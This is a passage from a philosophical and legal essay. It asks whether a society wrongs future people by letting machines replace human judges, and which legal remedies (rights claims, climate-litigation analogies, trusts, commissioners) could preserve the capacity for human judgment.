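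This second objection seems too quick. Suppose a clerk destroys Ivy's voting papers the day before her eighteenth birthday, to stop her voting the following week. She has no right to vote when he does it, but he surely violates the right she has on polling day. Rights can therefore be held in trust. But this example works because every adult citizen is entitled to voting papers. Nobody is entitled to a course in every subject, so we still need to know which options adults must keep open.

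Millum distinguishes three readings of Feinberg. On the strong reading, a child is owed every option an adult might permissibly choose, as far as feasible. Ivy would then be owed lessons in judging, but also in falconry and Sumerian, and she wouldn't have time for them all. The weak reading protects only the development of the basic capacities people need to run their own lives. Ivy has these. She can reason, plan and change her mind, and she could probably learn to judge if anyone could teach her. In Millum's terms, she lacks a *skill* and the *option* of using it. On the moderate reading, children are owed a reasonable range of skills and options. This is the most plausible version, but Millum points out that Feinberg gives no method for deciding what belongs in the range. Ivy has hundreds of careers to choose from, so she needs a further reason why judging should have been among them.

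### Is her contentment evidence?

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an approach that might supply this reason. They assess people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. They don't rely on satisfaction alone, because people get used to deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were an especially deprived group, but they had apparently come to expect very little.

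Philosophers call wishes that shrink to fit a person's circumstances adaptive preferences. If Ivy's wishes are adaptive, the country can't prove that she lacks nothing by asking her, but it doesn't follow that she lacks something. A doctor can examine a widow and find that she is malnourished, whatever she says. We can't examine Ivy in a similar way unless we have already decided that a good life includes the power to judge. Adapting is harmless when nobody was entitled to the thing they stopped wanting. Nussbaum herself observes, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), that children who want to fly like birds soon drop the wish and are probably better off for it.

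Nussbaum lists capabilities that she thinks everyone is entitled to, up to some minimum level. She also holds that having plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose the minimum for each capability is 50, and Ivy scores 90 for health but 20 for political control. Her average of 55 is above the minimum, but she still has far too little political control. On this view, the country can't answer a complaint about lost judgment by pointing to its cancer statistics.

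It is less clear that the list includes judging. One item is practical reason, the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan one's own life critically, which Ivy can do. Another is the ability to take part effectively in the political choices that govern her life. This item would support her claim if people can't control their courts without knowing how to decide a hard case, but that remains to be shown.

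In his late-1990s essay *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, the political philosopher Brian Barry tested the appeal to contentment by imagining people who had learned to enjoy walking on artificial grass among plastic trees while electronic birds sang overhead. He thought that something horrible would have happened to them if they didn't miss real grass, trees and birds. He concluded that we should leave later people able to live good lives by their own idea of what that means, and that this should include being able to live good lives by ours. On this view, Ivy would be owed the chance to judge if we think judging is part of a good life, but she would be free not to take it.

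The example is powerful partly because plastic trees are such poor copies, while the machines' rulings are at least as good as the old judges' by every measure the country has. A closer comparison would be artificial trees that cleaned the air better than real ones and were never in danger of falling on people. We might still want the real ones, but we would be less sure that people who felt differently had suffered something horrible.

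### A culture held in trust

In *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin faced the same difficulty when he asked whether a state that leaves people to choose their own way of life may spend their taxes on opera houses and museums. An economist might ask how much culture people want and what they would pay for it, but Dworkin argued that this has no clear answer because people's wants depend on the culture they grow up in. If we let opera die, later people who might have loved it won't know what they are missing.

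Dworkin therefore gave up trying to show that later people would prefer a rich culture. He distinguished particular works, such as a novel, from the structure that makes them possible, such as a shared language and a tradition of writing novels. A rich structure offers people many ways to find value in their lives. Dworkin thought it is better for people to have complex and deep forms of life open to them, whether or not they would miss them. He concluded that we are trustees of our culture and should leave its structure at least as rich as we found it.

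People can lack something without noticing, which is a good reply to the claim that nobody would miss judging. If a people's language lost every word for the difference between a mistake and a crime, they wouldn't notice the gap, because they would need those words to describe it. But they could no longer think clearly about that difference. Ivy may be in a similar position when she reads in Martin's old rulings that a father's conduct was "excusable but not justified".

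Dworkin also had to answer the charge that trustees would impose their own tastes. He said they should aim for variety and innovation, not for what officials consider excellent, and that this gives people more choices without making any for them. But someone who admires a simple life, as the Amish do, may deny that complexity is always an improvement.

Dworkin's trust may not help Ivy, for two further reasons. Trustees may usually sell one asset to buy another, so the people of year 0 could say that they replaced judging with other practices and left the culture just as rich. The trust also may not give her a claim. The beneficiaries of a legal trust can complain if the trustees waste it, and Dworkin did describe our duty as one of justice. But his main reason was that a richer culture is better for people, which might support only an undirected duty.

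Two mathematicians have recently defended a similar duty towards their own subject. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, imagine a future in which research has moved permanently beyond human mathematicians, even with machines to help them. They think that there would still be reason to teach people mathematics. Their argument for what they call intergenerational epistemic stewardship goes roughly as follows:

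1. Institutions ought to help people flourish.
2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even for a student who proves something already known.
3. So people who wish to take part should have a real opportunity to do so.
4. They can have it only if each generation deliberately trains the next, much as craftsmen train apprentices.
5. So people alive now should not destroy the conditions that later people will need.

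Hadari and Koberda don't ask anyone to preserve today's journals or university departments, or claim that people must go on making discoveries. One practical reason they give for caution is that we can't assume machines would restore the tradition if people let it die.

The argument applies to judging, with two complications. A trainee judge deciding a real case may put a child in a worse home, whereas a student who proves an old theorem leaves nobody worse off. The third step also concerns people who *wish* to take part, and Ivy doesn't. Hadari and Koberda could answer that she might have wished to if she had met a judge, and that an opportunity should exist before people decide whether they want it. This seems right for children in general, but it is a reason to offer them some kind of demanding intellectual life, not necessarily judging, and Ivy may already have one.

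### Skills we do without

In 1935 Avdo Međedović, a butcher in Montenegro who could not read, dictated a song of more than 12,000 lines to the American scholar Milman Parry. Singers like him learned their art from older singers, and almost nobody today could match him. Hardly anyone thinks our great-grandparents wronged us by learning to read instead of learning this art. Most of us also don't feel cheated that we can't steer a ship by the stars.

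Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) note in *AI as Part of Self* that writing, arithmetic and calculators often reorganised mental work without making people less capable overall. A reader who can't recite a long epic can still compare fifty of them. The people of year 110 may also have developed abilities that we can't imagine. A medieval knight would have pitied a man who couldn't ride or fight, as a Victorian headmaster would have pitied one who couldn't write Latin verse. Each would have counted his favourite skill among those everybody needs, and we may be doing the same with judging.

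People sometimes come to want skills that their grandparents never had. By the 1970s, Hawaiians had lost the art of crossing the ocean without instruments. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided a Hawaiian canoe to Tahiti by the stars, winds and waves, and later taught Hawaiians to do it themselves. Their enthusiasm shows that it is risky to assume nobody will ever miss a lost skill. It doesn't show that anyone owed them the skill, though many people wronged Hawaiians in other ways.

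Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that tasks and skills can become obsolete. We may no longer need students to produce essays, because machines can write them. But Yao warns that it doesn't follow that we no longer need what students learned by writing, such as how to recognise good evidence or when to resist a conclusion. Similarly, the country may not need Ivy's rulings but may still need what people used to learn by making such rulings.

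### Who can tell whether the machines are right?

A captain who has never learned to navigate by the stars can still tell whether her satellite receiver works by whether the ship reaches port. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The officers who made that decision didn't need to be good at the skill to see that it had become useful again as a backup.

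Judging is different because no rule settles what counts as a good custody ruling. Suppose the machine gives great weight to a child's schooling. To decide whether it gives *too much*, somebody has to weigh schooling against a grandmother's company or a father's temper, which is much of what a judge does. If nobody can do this well, the country has lost its means of checking the machines. It also can't tell whether human judgment is obsolete, whereas people can decide whether reciting epics is still worthwhile without being able to recite one.

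Yao calls this sort of loss *capacity dissolution*. Decisions are still made, and may even improve, but people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair them. Unlike ordinary loss of skill, this can happen even while a few specialists remain competent and the law still allows appeals. Yao imagines a machine that carries out any task perfectly once people have set its goals. People would still have to set those goals, ask for reasons, challenge results, refuse or redesign the system, and take part in the practices where they learn to do these things.

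The machine in the test case has taken over more than Yao's machine has. It weighs a child's schooling against her attachment to her father, and so partly decides what the courts are for. Yao would say it has gone beyond carrying out tasks to making moral and political judgments. Yao's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure what people lose, but it gives a good reason to put judging in a different class from navigation.

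The argument may exaggerate how helpless Ivy is. She still decides whether to forgive a friend and how to treat a difficult colleague. Jurors today have no legal training, yet they decide serious cases, so perhaps Ivy could read a ruling and see that it was cruel. But jurors hear lawyers argue each side and have a judge to guide them, and Ivy has no such help. She could probably spot a gross error, but it would be harder for her to notice that thousands of reasonable-looking rulings had slowly come to favour richer parents.

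Even so, the argument doesn't show that Ivy herself should have learned to judge. Most people today can't decide a difficult custody case, and nobody has wronged them, because other people can. Yao similarly asks only that enough ability survives among the people affected, the professionals who deal with them and the wider public. So Ivy can most plausibly claim that she is owed three things she lacks in year 110: a country where some people can judge, access to those people, and a fair chance of becoming one of them.

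John Rawls's theory of justice gives this claim a possible basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rawls thought that each generation owes the next whatever it needs to establish and preserve just institutions, but doesn't have to make later people any richer once those institutions are secure. If a country's courts stay just only while some citizens can recognise an unjust ruling, the people of year 0 owed their successors some citizens with that ability, whether or not anyone would miss them. If machines alone could keep the courts just, Rawls's principle would not require such citizens.

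### If the machines never go wrong

This makes judgment valuable mainly as a safeguard, and the test case is a country where things go well without it. If a ferry crosses the sea without lifeboats and arrives safely, the passengers can still complain, because the company exposed them to a danger they hadn't accepted. So people can be owed a safeguard that they turn out not to need. But the complaint gets weaker as the danger shrinks, and nobody is owed a safeguard against a negligible danger.

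Even if the country's people are on the pond, as its defenders may say, Ivy can't tell from its statistics, which may leave out something important. She would have to trust the machines, or the records of people who died before she was born. That gives her a reason to want human judges even if the machines are faultless.

Suppose fifty experienced judges from abroad inspect the machines every year, publish their reasons and find nothing wrong. Ivy's country then has a reliable check, which removes most of her complaint about safety. Hadari and Koberda might object that a community which can't question, replace or govern the systems it depends on has lost a kind of freedom, however reliable those systems are. Ivy's fellow citizens aren't powerless, because they could dismiss the foreign judges or vote to switch the machines off, but they couldn't tell whether either choice would be a mistake.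 That is a real weakness in a people who are supposed to govern themselves, though we accept something like it whenever voters rely on economists or engineers.

People might be owed a capacity even if their safety doesn't depend on it. A girl whose parents never let her hear music might grow up healthy and content, and have no practical use for music. Many people would still say that her parents wronged her, because they could so easily have given her something so valuable. Anyone who thinks that judging enriches a life as music does can say the same about Tom, whom old judges could have taught in a spare room. But this wouldn't entitle him to practise on families who wanted the machine.

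## What can rights-based law do about the loss, and what needs other remedies?

Leila, who is 20 when the last training course closes, could take the council to court. To win, she would need five things:

1. *Standing*, the legal entitlement to bring a claim. Usually this means that the closure affects her personally.
2. *A defendant* who owed her a duty.
3. *Causation*, a link between what the defendant did and what she lost.
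4. *No waiver*, since people who have given up a right can't sue over it.
5. *A remedy*, something the court can order that would help.

She does well on most of these. She had applied for a place, and she would probably have got one if the course had stayed open. She never agreed to the closure, and a court could order the council to reopen the course or the state to pay Martin to teach her. But she would struggle to show that anyone owed her a duty, because few legal systems give a 20-year-old a right to lessons in a particular skill.

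Daniel would have a stronger legal claim if his country had a rule like Article 22 of the GDPR, though Adams-Prassl considers that article a failure. But if he won, a person would take part in deciding his case, and nobody would have to train the next judge. Ruth agreed to give up her cases, so she has probably waived any claim.

### Suing too late

Suppose Ivy sues in year 135, when she is 25. She shares her complaint with 50 million other people, and courts often turn away claimants who are no more affected than everyone else. The people who closed the courses are dead, but she could sue the state, which still exists.

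Causation is harder to prove. Courts usually ask whether the claimant would have suffered the loss if the defendant had behaved properly. Each institution can answer that even if it had kept its own course open, judgment would still have died out.

Judges have sometimes relaxed this test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the cases of workers who had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs and developed a fatal cancer. Nobody could tell which employer's dust had caused it. The judges allowed claims against any employer that had wrongly exposed the workers, because otherwise every employer would have escaped liability. A court could treat the state and the councils similarly, but the employers had all breached a duty to their workers, and Ivy would still have to prove that the state and the councils owed her one.

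Even if Ivy won, compensation couldn't give her what she lost. Compensation is supposed to put people where they would have been if nobody had wronged them. If a neighbour wrecks Ivy's car, money does this well because she can buy another. In year 60 Tom could have used money to buy lessons from a retired judge, but in year 135 nobody can sell Ivy lessons. If a court awarded every citizen £1,000, the state would have to raise £50 billion by taxing the people it was paying. They would end up about as rich as before and no better at judging. A payment or an apology might still acknowledge that the state had wronged them.

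Nobody in the country could decide Ivy's case, either. No rule settles how much the country owed her, and people there no longer have the judgment to work it out, so a machine would have to decide whether the country wronged her by leaving such decisions to machines.

A lawsuit would do much more good while people can still teach, which in the test case means before year 75. But at that point most of the harm is still in the future, many people contribute to it, and it affects nearly everyone. Courts have recently faced all these difficulties in climate change cases.

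### A budget that runs out

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. It contained little about later years. A group of people, some very young, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in a case usually known as *Neubauer*, after the activist Luisa Neubauer.

The court summarised its 2021 decision in *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). It held that the Act violated the complainants' freedom. Because nearly everything people do still produces greenhouse gases, emitting too much before 2030 would force the German state to restrict people's lives drastically later, and the constitution itself would require those restrictions. The court did not find that lawmakers had failed in their duty to protect people's lives and health, because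 lawmakers have considerable freedom in how they fulfil that duty. It gave them until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions cuts would continue after 2030.

Winter (2021) reports the figures behind this reasoning in *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights*. Government advisers had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The Act would have left less than one gigatonne of that for the period after 2030.

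The complainants could bring their case before the restrictions arrived. As Winter explains, the court accepted complaints about future effects when an irreversible chain of events had already begun, even if the same events affected many other people. But the people whose freedom it protected were already alive. The state also has a duty to protect future generations, but this duty gives them no rights of their own. German lawyers call it an objective duty, and it is close to an undirected one.

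Trained judges in the test case are rather like Germany's carbon budget. In year 10, half the courses have closed, and Clara, who is 11, could argue that the state is using up a stock of teachers she will need. A court could order the state to publish a plan showing how many people will be able to decide hard cases in years 30, 50 and 70. The order would not require any family to accept a human judge, but the state might find it hard to write an honest plan without promising to train people.

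The comparison fails in two ways. First, Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, so the court could be confident that harsh restrictions would follow. Clara would need a similar article about judgment. The constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, which many German lawyers take to mean human beings, but this covers only the courts, not hospitals or councils. Second, the German complainants feared that the state would forbid things they were free to do. In the test case, Clara will remain free to learn how to judge but will find nobody to teach her.

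### Individuals and associations

The German court heard the individuals but turned away two environmental associations because they had no standing under German law. Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights heard an association and turned away the individuals.

*Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned four older women and an association of older women who said that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people can't bring a claim on the public's behalf about something that doesn't directly affect them. The European Court of Human Rights set an especially high threshold for individuals in climate cases and held that none of the four women met it. But it allowed the association to act for its members and ruled that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private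 and family life, partly because it had never set a numerical limit on the country's emissions. It also found that Swiss courts had failed to take the association's case seriously. It left Switzerland to work out what to do next, with help from the Committee of Ministers, which supervises such judgments.

*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim status in ECHR law* calls the ruling an important step, but argues that it effectively excludes individuals. This might not matter much to Martin, because he could found an association of people who want human judging to continue. The association could represent them in court without proving that the closures hurt any one of them more than everyone else.

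However, his association would struggle with the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights relied on strong scientific evidence that climate change makes people ill and kills them. The evidence that machines make people lose skills is much weaker, and the colonoscopy trials conflict. The right in the Swiss case also protects people's health and well-being, which the machines in the test case improve, whereas heatwaves threatened the women's health.

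Timing is also a problem. Someone who complains to the Strasbourg court about a future violation must generally produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that it is likely to affect them personally. In year 5 of the test case, 750 courses are still open, and a fear that they will all close looks like speculation. By year 18 the danger is obvious, but only 100 courses are left.

### Too small or too broad

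Lalonde's *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change* (2026) describes how Canadian climate cases can fail whether they challenge one government project or many government acts. Four young people challenged the government's purchase and expansion of a single oil pipeline, and a court found no evidence that this had violated their rights. Lalonde and 14 others instead challenged the government's conduct as a whole. A judge dismissed their case in 2020, partly because it challenged too many acts at once, but an appeal court later allowed part of it to continue.

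Anyone who sued over the training courses could face the same dilemma. If Leila challenges one closure, the council replies that closing its one course made no difference. If she challenges all 1,000, the state replies that no court can review twenty years of decisions by a thousand institutions.

The International Court of Justice addressed this problem in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which answers a legal question without deciding a dispute between states. The court held that each state that wrongly damages the climate can be held responsible, even though other states have damaged it too. It also said that a court can find that a state broke its obligations without proof that the breach caused any particular damage, but can award compensation only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage.

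This would help Ivy. Even if a court awarded her no money, it could follow the same approach and declare that her country had failed in any duties it had. It would not need to work out which closure left her unable to judge.

The International Court of Justice also held that all states owe one another the duty to protect the climate, so a state can complain of a breach that hasn't injured it. A similar arrangement could cover a duty to preserve judgment, whose breach may have no particular victim, but other states would have less interest in enforcing it. One country's emissions warm everyone's atmosphere, whereas a country that stops judging leaves other countries still able to judge, and could even borrow some of their judges. Other states would have a stronger interest if nearly all countries were giving up judging at once.

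### Rights for people who don't exist yet

The two international courts that gave advisory opinions on climate change in 2025 treated future generations differently. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a human right to a healthy climate in *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025). Each person has this right individually. It also protects a collective interest that present and future generations share with other species, and in this collective form it belongs "indivisibly and non-exclusively" to everyone who shares the interest.

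A right of this kind would avoid one of the main obstacles in the test case, because Ruth can waive her own claims but not a right that she holds indivisibly with millions of other people, including some who haven't been born. But the people who share the right may not want the same thing. Almost nobody benefits from a ruined climate in the long run, whereas most people in the test case prefer the machines. If only those who want human judging share the interest, the group shrinks as people stop wanting to judge, and by year 100 it may have no living members.

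The International Court of Justice was more cautious. It described intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, as the idea that people alive now are "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions. But it used this idea only to interpret existing rules. States must take future people's interests into account when they carry out their obligations, and whether an individual can bring a claim depends on the treaty. Lalonde regrets that the court didn't say future people have human rights, and argues that future people remain in a legal grey area.

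The Maastricht Principles, which a group of experts adopted in February 2023, do say so. Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) published them in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. They interpret human rights law but are not a treaty, so they don't bind states by themselves. According to OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles*, they require states to set up institutions that represent future generations and to give those representatives standing in court. Victims are entitled to reparation. According to *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), from the Irish legal organisation PILA, this means restoring what they lost where possible and compensating them where it isn't, and it may include a public apology.

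Under such a system, somebody could go to court for Ivy in year 10, a century before her birth, which would be much better than a lawsuit in year 135. But her representative would have to guess what she would want. A lawyer for future people in a climate case can safely assume that they won't want their homes to flood. Ivy's lawyer knows that she may one day need a machine to find her cancer, and might honestly conclude that closing the courses serves her interests. The non-identity problem also remains, because if the lawyer wins, Ivy will probably never be born.

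*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* criticises the whole approach, arguing that nobody can identify the holders of these rights or specify what the rights cover, and that talk of future people may distract us from our duties to people alive now. It adds that constitutions already contain duties that protect future conditions without giving rights to people who don't yet exist. *Neubauer* supports this, since the German court secured a better climate plan without recognising future generations as right-holders. But the case needed complainants whose own freedom was at stake. If everyone alive in the test case is content, there may be nobody among them who can bring a claim, and a representative for future people might be the only one who would.

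The United Nations has linked future generations and AI only loosely. In September 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, as annexes to the same agreement. The declaration concerns future people's needs and interests, but neither annex gives them a right to have humans keep making decisions.

### Keeping a practice alive without a right-holder

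Some laws protect valuable things without requiring a victim to complain. Under UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, states agree to safeguard practices and skills that communities recognise as part of their heritage and pass down through generations. Safeguarding includes helping people teach these practices and skills. No individual can sue under the convention.

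UNESCO's list of the world's intangible heritage already includes a form of judging. In 2009 it added Valencia's Water Tribunal, together with a similar council in Murcia. Every Thursday, outside Valencia's cathedral, farmers elected by their neighbours settle disputes over irrigation water. They hear both sides aloud and decide on the spot, and Spanish law treats their decision as binding. The farmers exercise human judgment in the full sense, and any of them could later appear before the tribunal himself.

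The example shows that a state can protect judging as heritage without reducing it to a performance. But farmers still value that tribunal and bring their disputes to it. The convention protects what a community recognises as its heritage, so it would help Martin in year 10 but might do nothing in year 60, when few people care. A listing also couldn't make families bring their disputes to his court.

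A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner monitors them. The commissioner can't overrule a council but can investigate it and make recommendations, which the council must normally follow unless it has a good reason not to.

In the test case, each council knew about its own course, but a commissioner like this could have counted all of them and warned in year 10 that half had gone. The next council to close one would have had to explain itself in public. However, when opponents of a school closure in the Afan Valley tried to rely on the law, a High Court judge refused to let their challenge proceed because she thought the duty was too general for individuals to enforce. A council determined to save money can listen to the commissioner and still close the course.

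Most trusts exist for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse the money. English law generally refuses to recognise a trust that has only a purpose, because nobody could enforce it. Charitable trusts are the main exception, since the Attorney General can enforce them for the public. A charitable trust to advance learning therefore creates an enforceable legal duty, even though no student has a right to the money.

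Suppose the country in the test case puts £1 billion into such a trust in year 5, which costs each citizen £20. If the fund earns 5% a year after inflation, which is optimistic, it can spend £50 million a year, enough to train everyone needed in the earlier example. Later governments couldn't simply spend the money on something else.

The trust could pay for teachers, but trainees also need real cases. It might offer couples £5,000 to let a human judge hear their case, which would cost another £10 million a year for 2,000 couples. Mostly couples who needed the money would accept, so poorer families would bear most of the extra bad decisions. Starting with disputes over small sums would be fairer, because the trust could cover the losses of anyone harmed by a mistake.

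American courts apply a related idea to public property. In 1869 Illinois gave a railway company much of the lake bed beneath Chicago's harbour, but it later revoked the grant. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state could take the land back, because the state held it in trust for the public and couldn't give it away for good. *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), by the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, extended the idea of a trust to the whole planet, including cultural as well as natural resources. Like Dworkin, who thought of us as trustees of our culture, she wanted each generation to leave the next a wide range of options.

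By analogy, the state in the test case could let machines decide its cases but couldn't give up its ability to resume deciding them itself. The principle is attractive but goes far beyond what courts have accepted. The analogy is also imperfect because a skill, unlike a harbour, is lost if a government neglects it for eighty years.

### What may a liberal state do?

All these measures have drawbacks, and some would restrict people's choices. A critic may ask what justifies the state in preventing the loss of judgment if it wrongs nobody.

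Mill argues in *On Liberty* that a state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good isn't a sufficient reason. This is now called the harm principle. Suppose the country forbids couples to take their custody cases to the machine. Both parents want the machine, and their child would probably be better off with its decision. It is hard to find any harm that the ban prevents, though it clearly causes some.

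Feinberg reached a similar conclusion in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), where he argued that a free-floating evil, which gives nobody a grievance, is hardly ever a good enough reason to punish anyone. So even if we are certain that the loss of judgment is an evil, we shouldn't imprison Ruth for retiring from judgment.

But neither argument rules out every measure. Feinberg was writing about crimes, so his argument doesn't rule out a training fund. Mill thought that the state could compel people to give evidence in court and to do their fair share of any joint work that society needs. If a country needs some citizens who can tell whether the machines are going wrong, jury service might count as work of this kind. This argument for compulsory service depends on a danger to other people, so it is weaker if the machines are extremely safe.

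Mill also valued juries because he thought it was often desirable for citizens to do a job "as a means to their own mental education", even where officials would do it better. He offered this as a reason for governments not to take over too much, and it fits the test case well. But it leaves out the person whose case is being decided, and what jurors learn doesn't make up for convicting an innocent defendant.

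Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) lets the state do more. Raz was a perfectionist, meaning he thought that governments may help people live good lives and needn't stay neutral about what a good life is. He thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, and concluded that a government may tax people to provide worthwhile options. But he agreed with Mill that governments shouldn't use bans and prisons to stop bad choices that harm nobody, because such coercion interferes with too much of a person's life.

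On Raz's view, the country may pay for Leila's lessons if judging is a valuable way to spend a life, but it may not force couples to come before her.

John Rawls would have objected even to the payment if its only justification were that judging is an excellent activity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he opposed taxing people to support the arts and sciences on that ground alone. But he accepted such taxes if they helped secure everyone's equal liberties, so he could have supported training judges as a check on the machines. The disagreement between Raz and Rawls therefore matters most when the machines are safe and only the value of judging itself is at stake.

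Some measures fall between a payment and a ban. The courts could send every couple to a human judge unless they asked for the machine. If a fifth of couples didn't ask, trainees would have the 2,000 cases a year they need, and nobody would have forced these couples to take part. But about 100 families a year would still get a worse decision, many of them because they hadn't read the form. The state would be exploiting their inattention, and it would be more honest to ask openly for volunteers.

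### Matching remedies to answers

The choice of remedy also depends on how much weight the interest in judgment has against the machines' benefits. Rights usually take priority over ordinary benefits, so a town may not lock up an innocent man to help his neighbours sleep better. But courts limit many rights for good reasons, and in the test case the families who want the machine may have rights too.

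Duties owed to no one in particular are easier to outweigh. In *Neubauer*, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the duty to protect the climate doesn't take absolute priority over other interests but gains weight as climate change gets worse. A duty to preserve judgment could work the same way. It might count for little in year 5, when 750 courses are open, and for a great deal in year 19, when only 50 are left.

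| If the loss of judgment | The law could | Who could act | Against the machines' benefits, the interest in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrongs persons | give them a claim to a human hearing (Daniel), to lessons (Leila, Tom) or to a plan while teachers remain (Clara) | the person wronged, or an association acting for its members | overrides ordinary benefits, but a court must weigh it against other people's rights, such as a family's claim to the better decision |
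| is wrong but wrongs no one | impose a public duty to keep judgment alive, supported by a commissioner, a charitable trust or jury service | a public official, such as the commissioner or the Attorney General | is weighed, and counts for more as fewer teachers remain |
| is bad but not wrong | encourage people to judge, through subsidies, heritage listings and voluntary tribunals, but not punish them for stopping | governments and donors, if they choose to | is weighed and may lose, though a value conservative gives it extra weight because the practice already exists |
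| is neither bad nor wrong | leave judging alone, and check the machines in other ways | nobody needs to act for judgment's sake | has no weight of its own |
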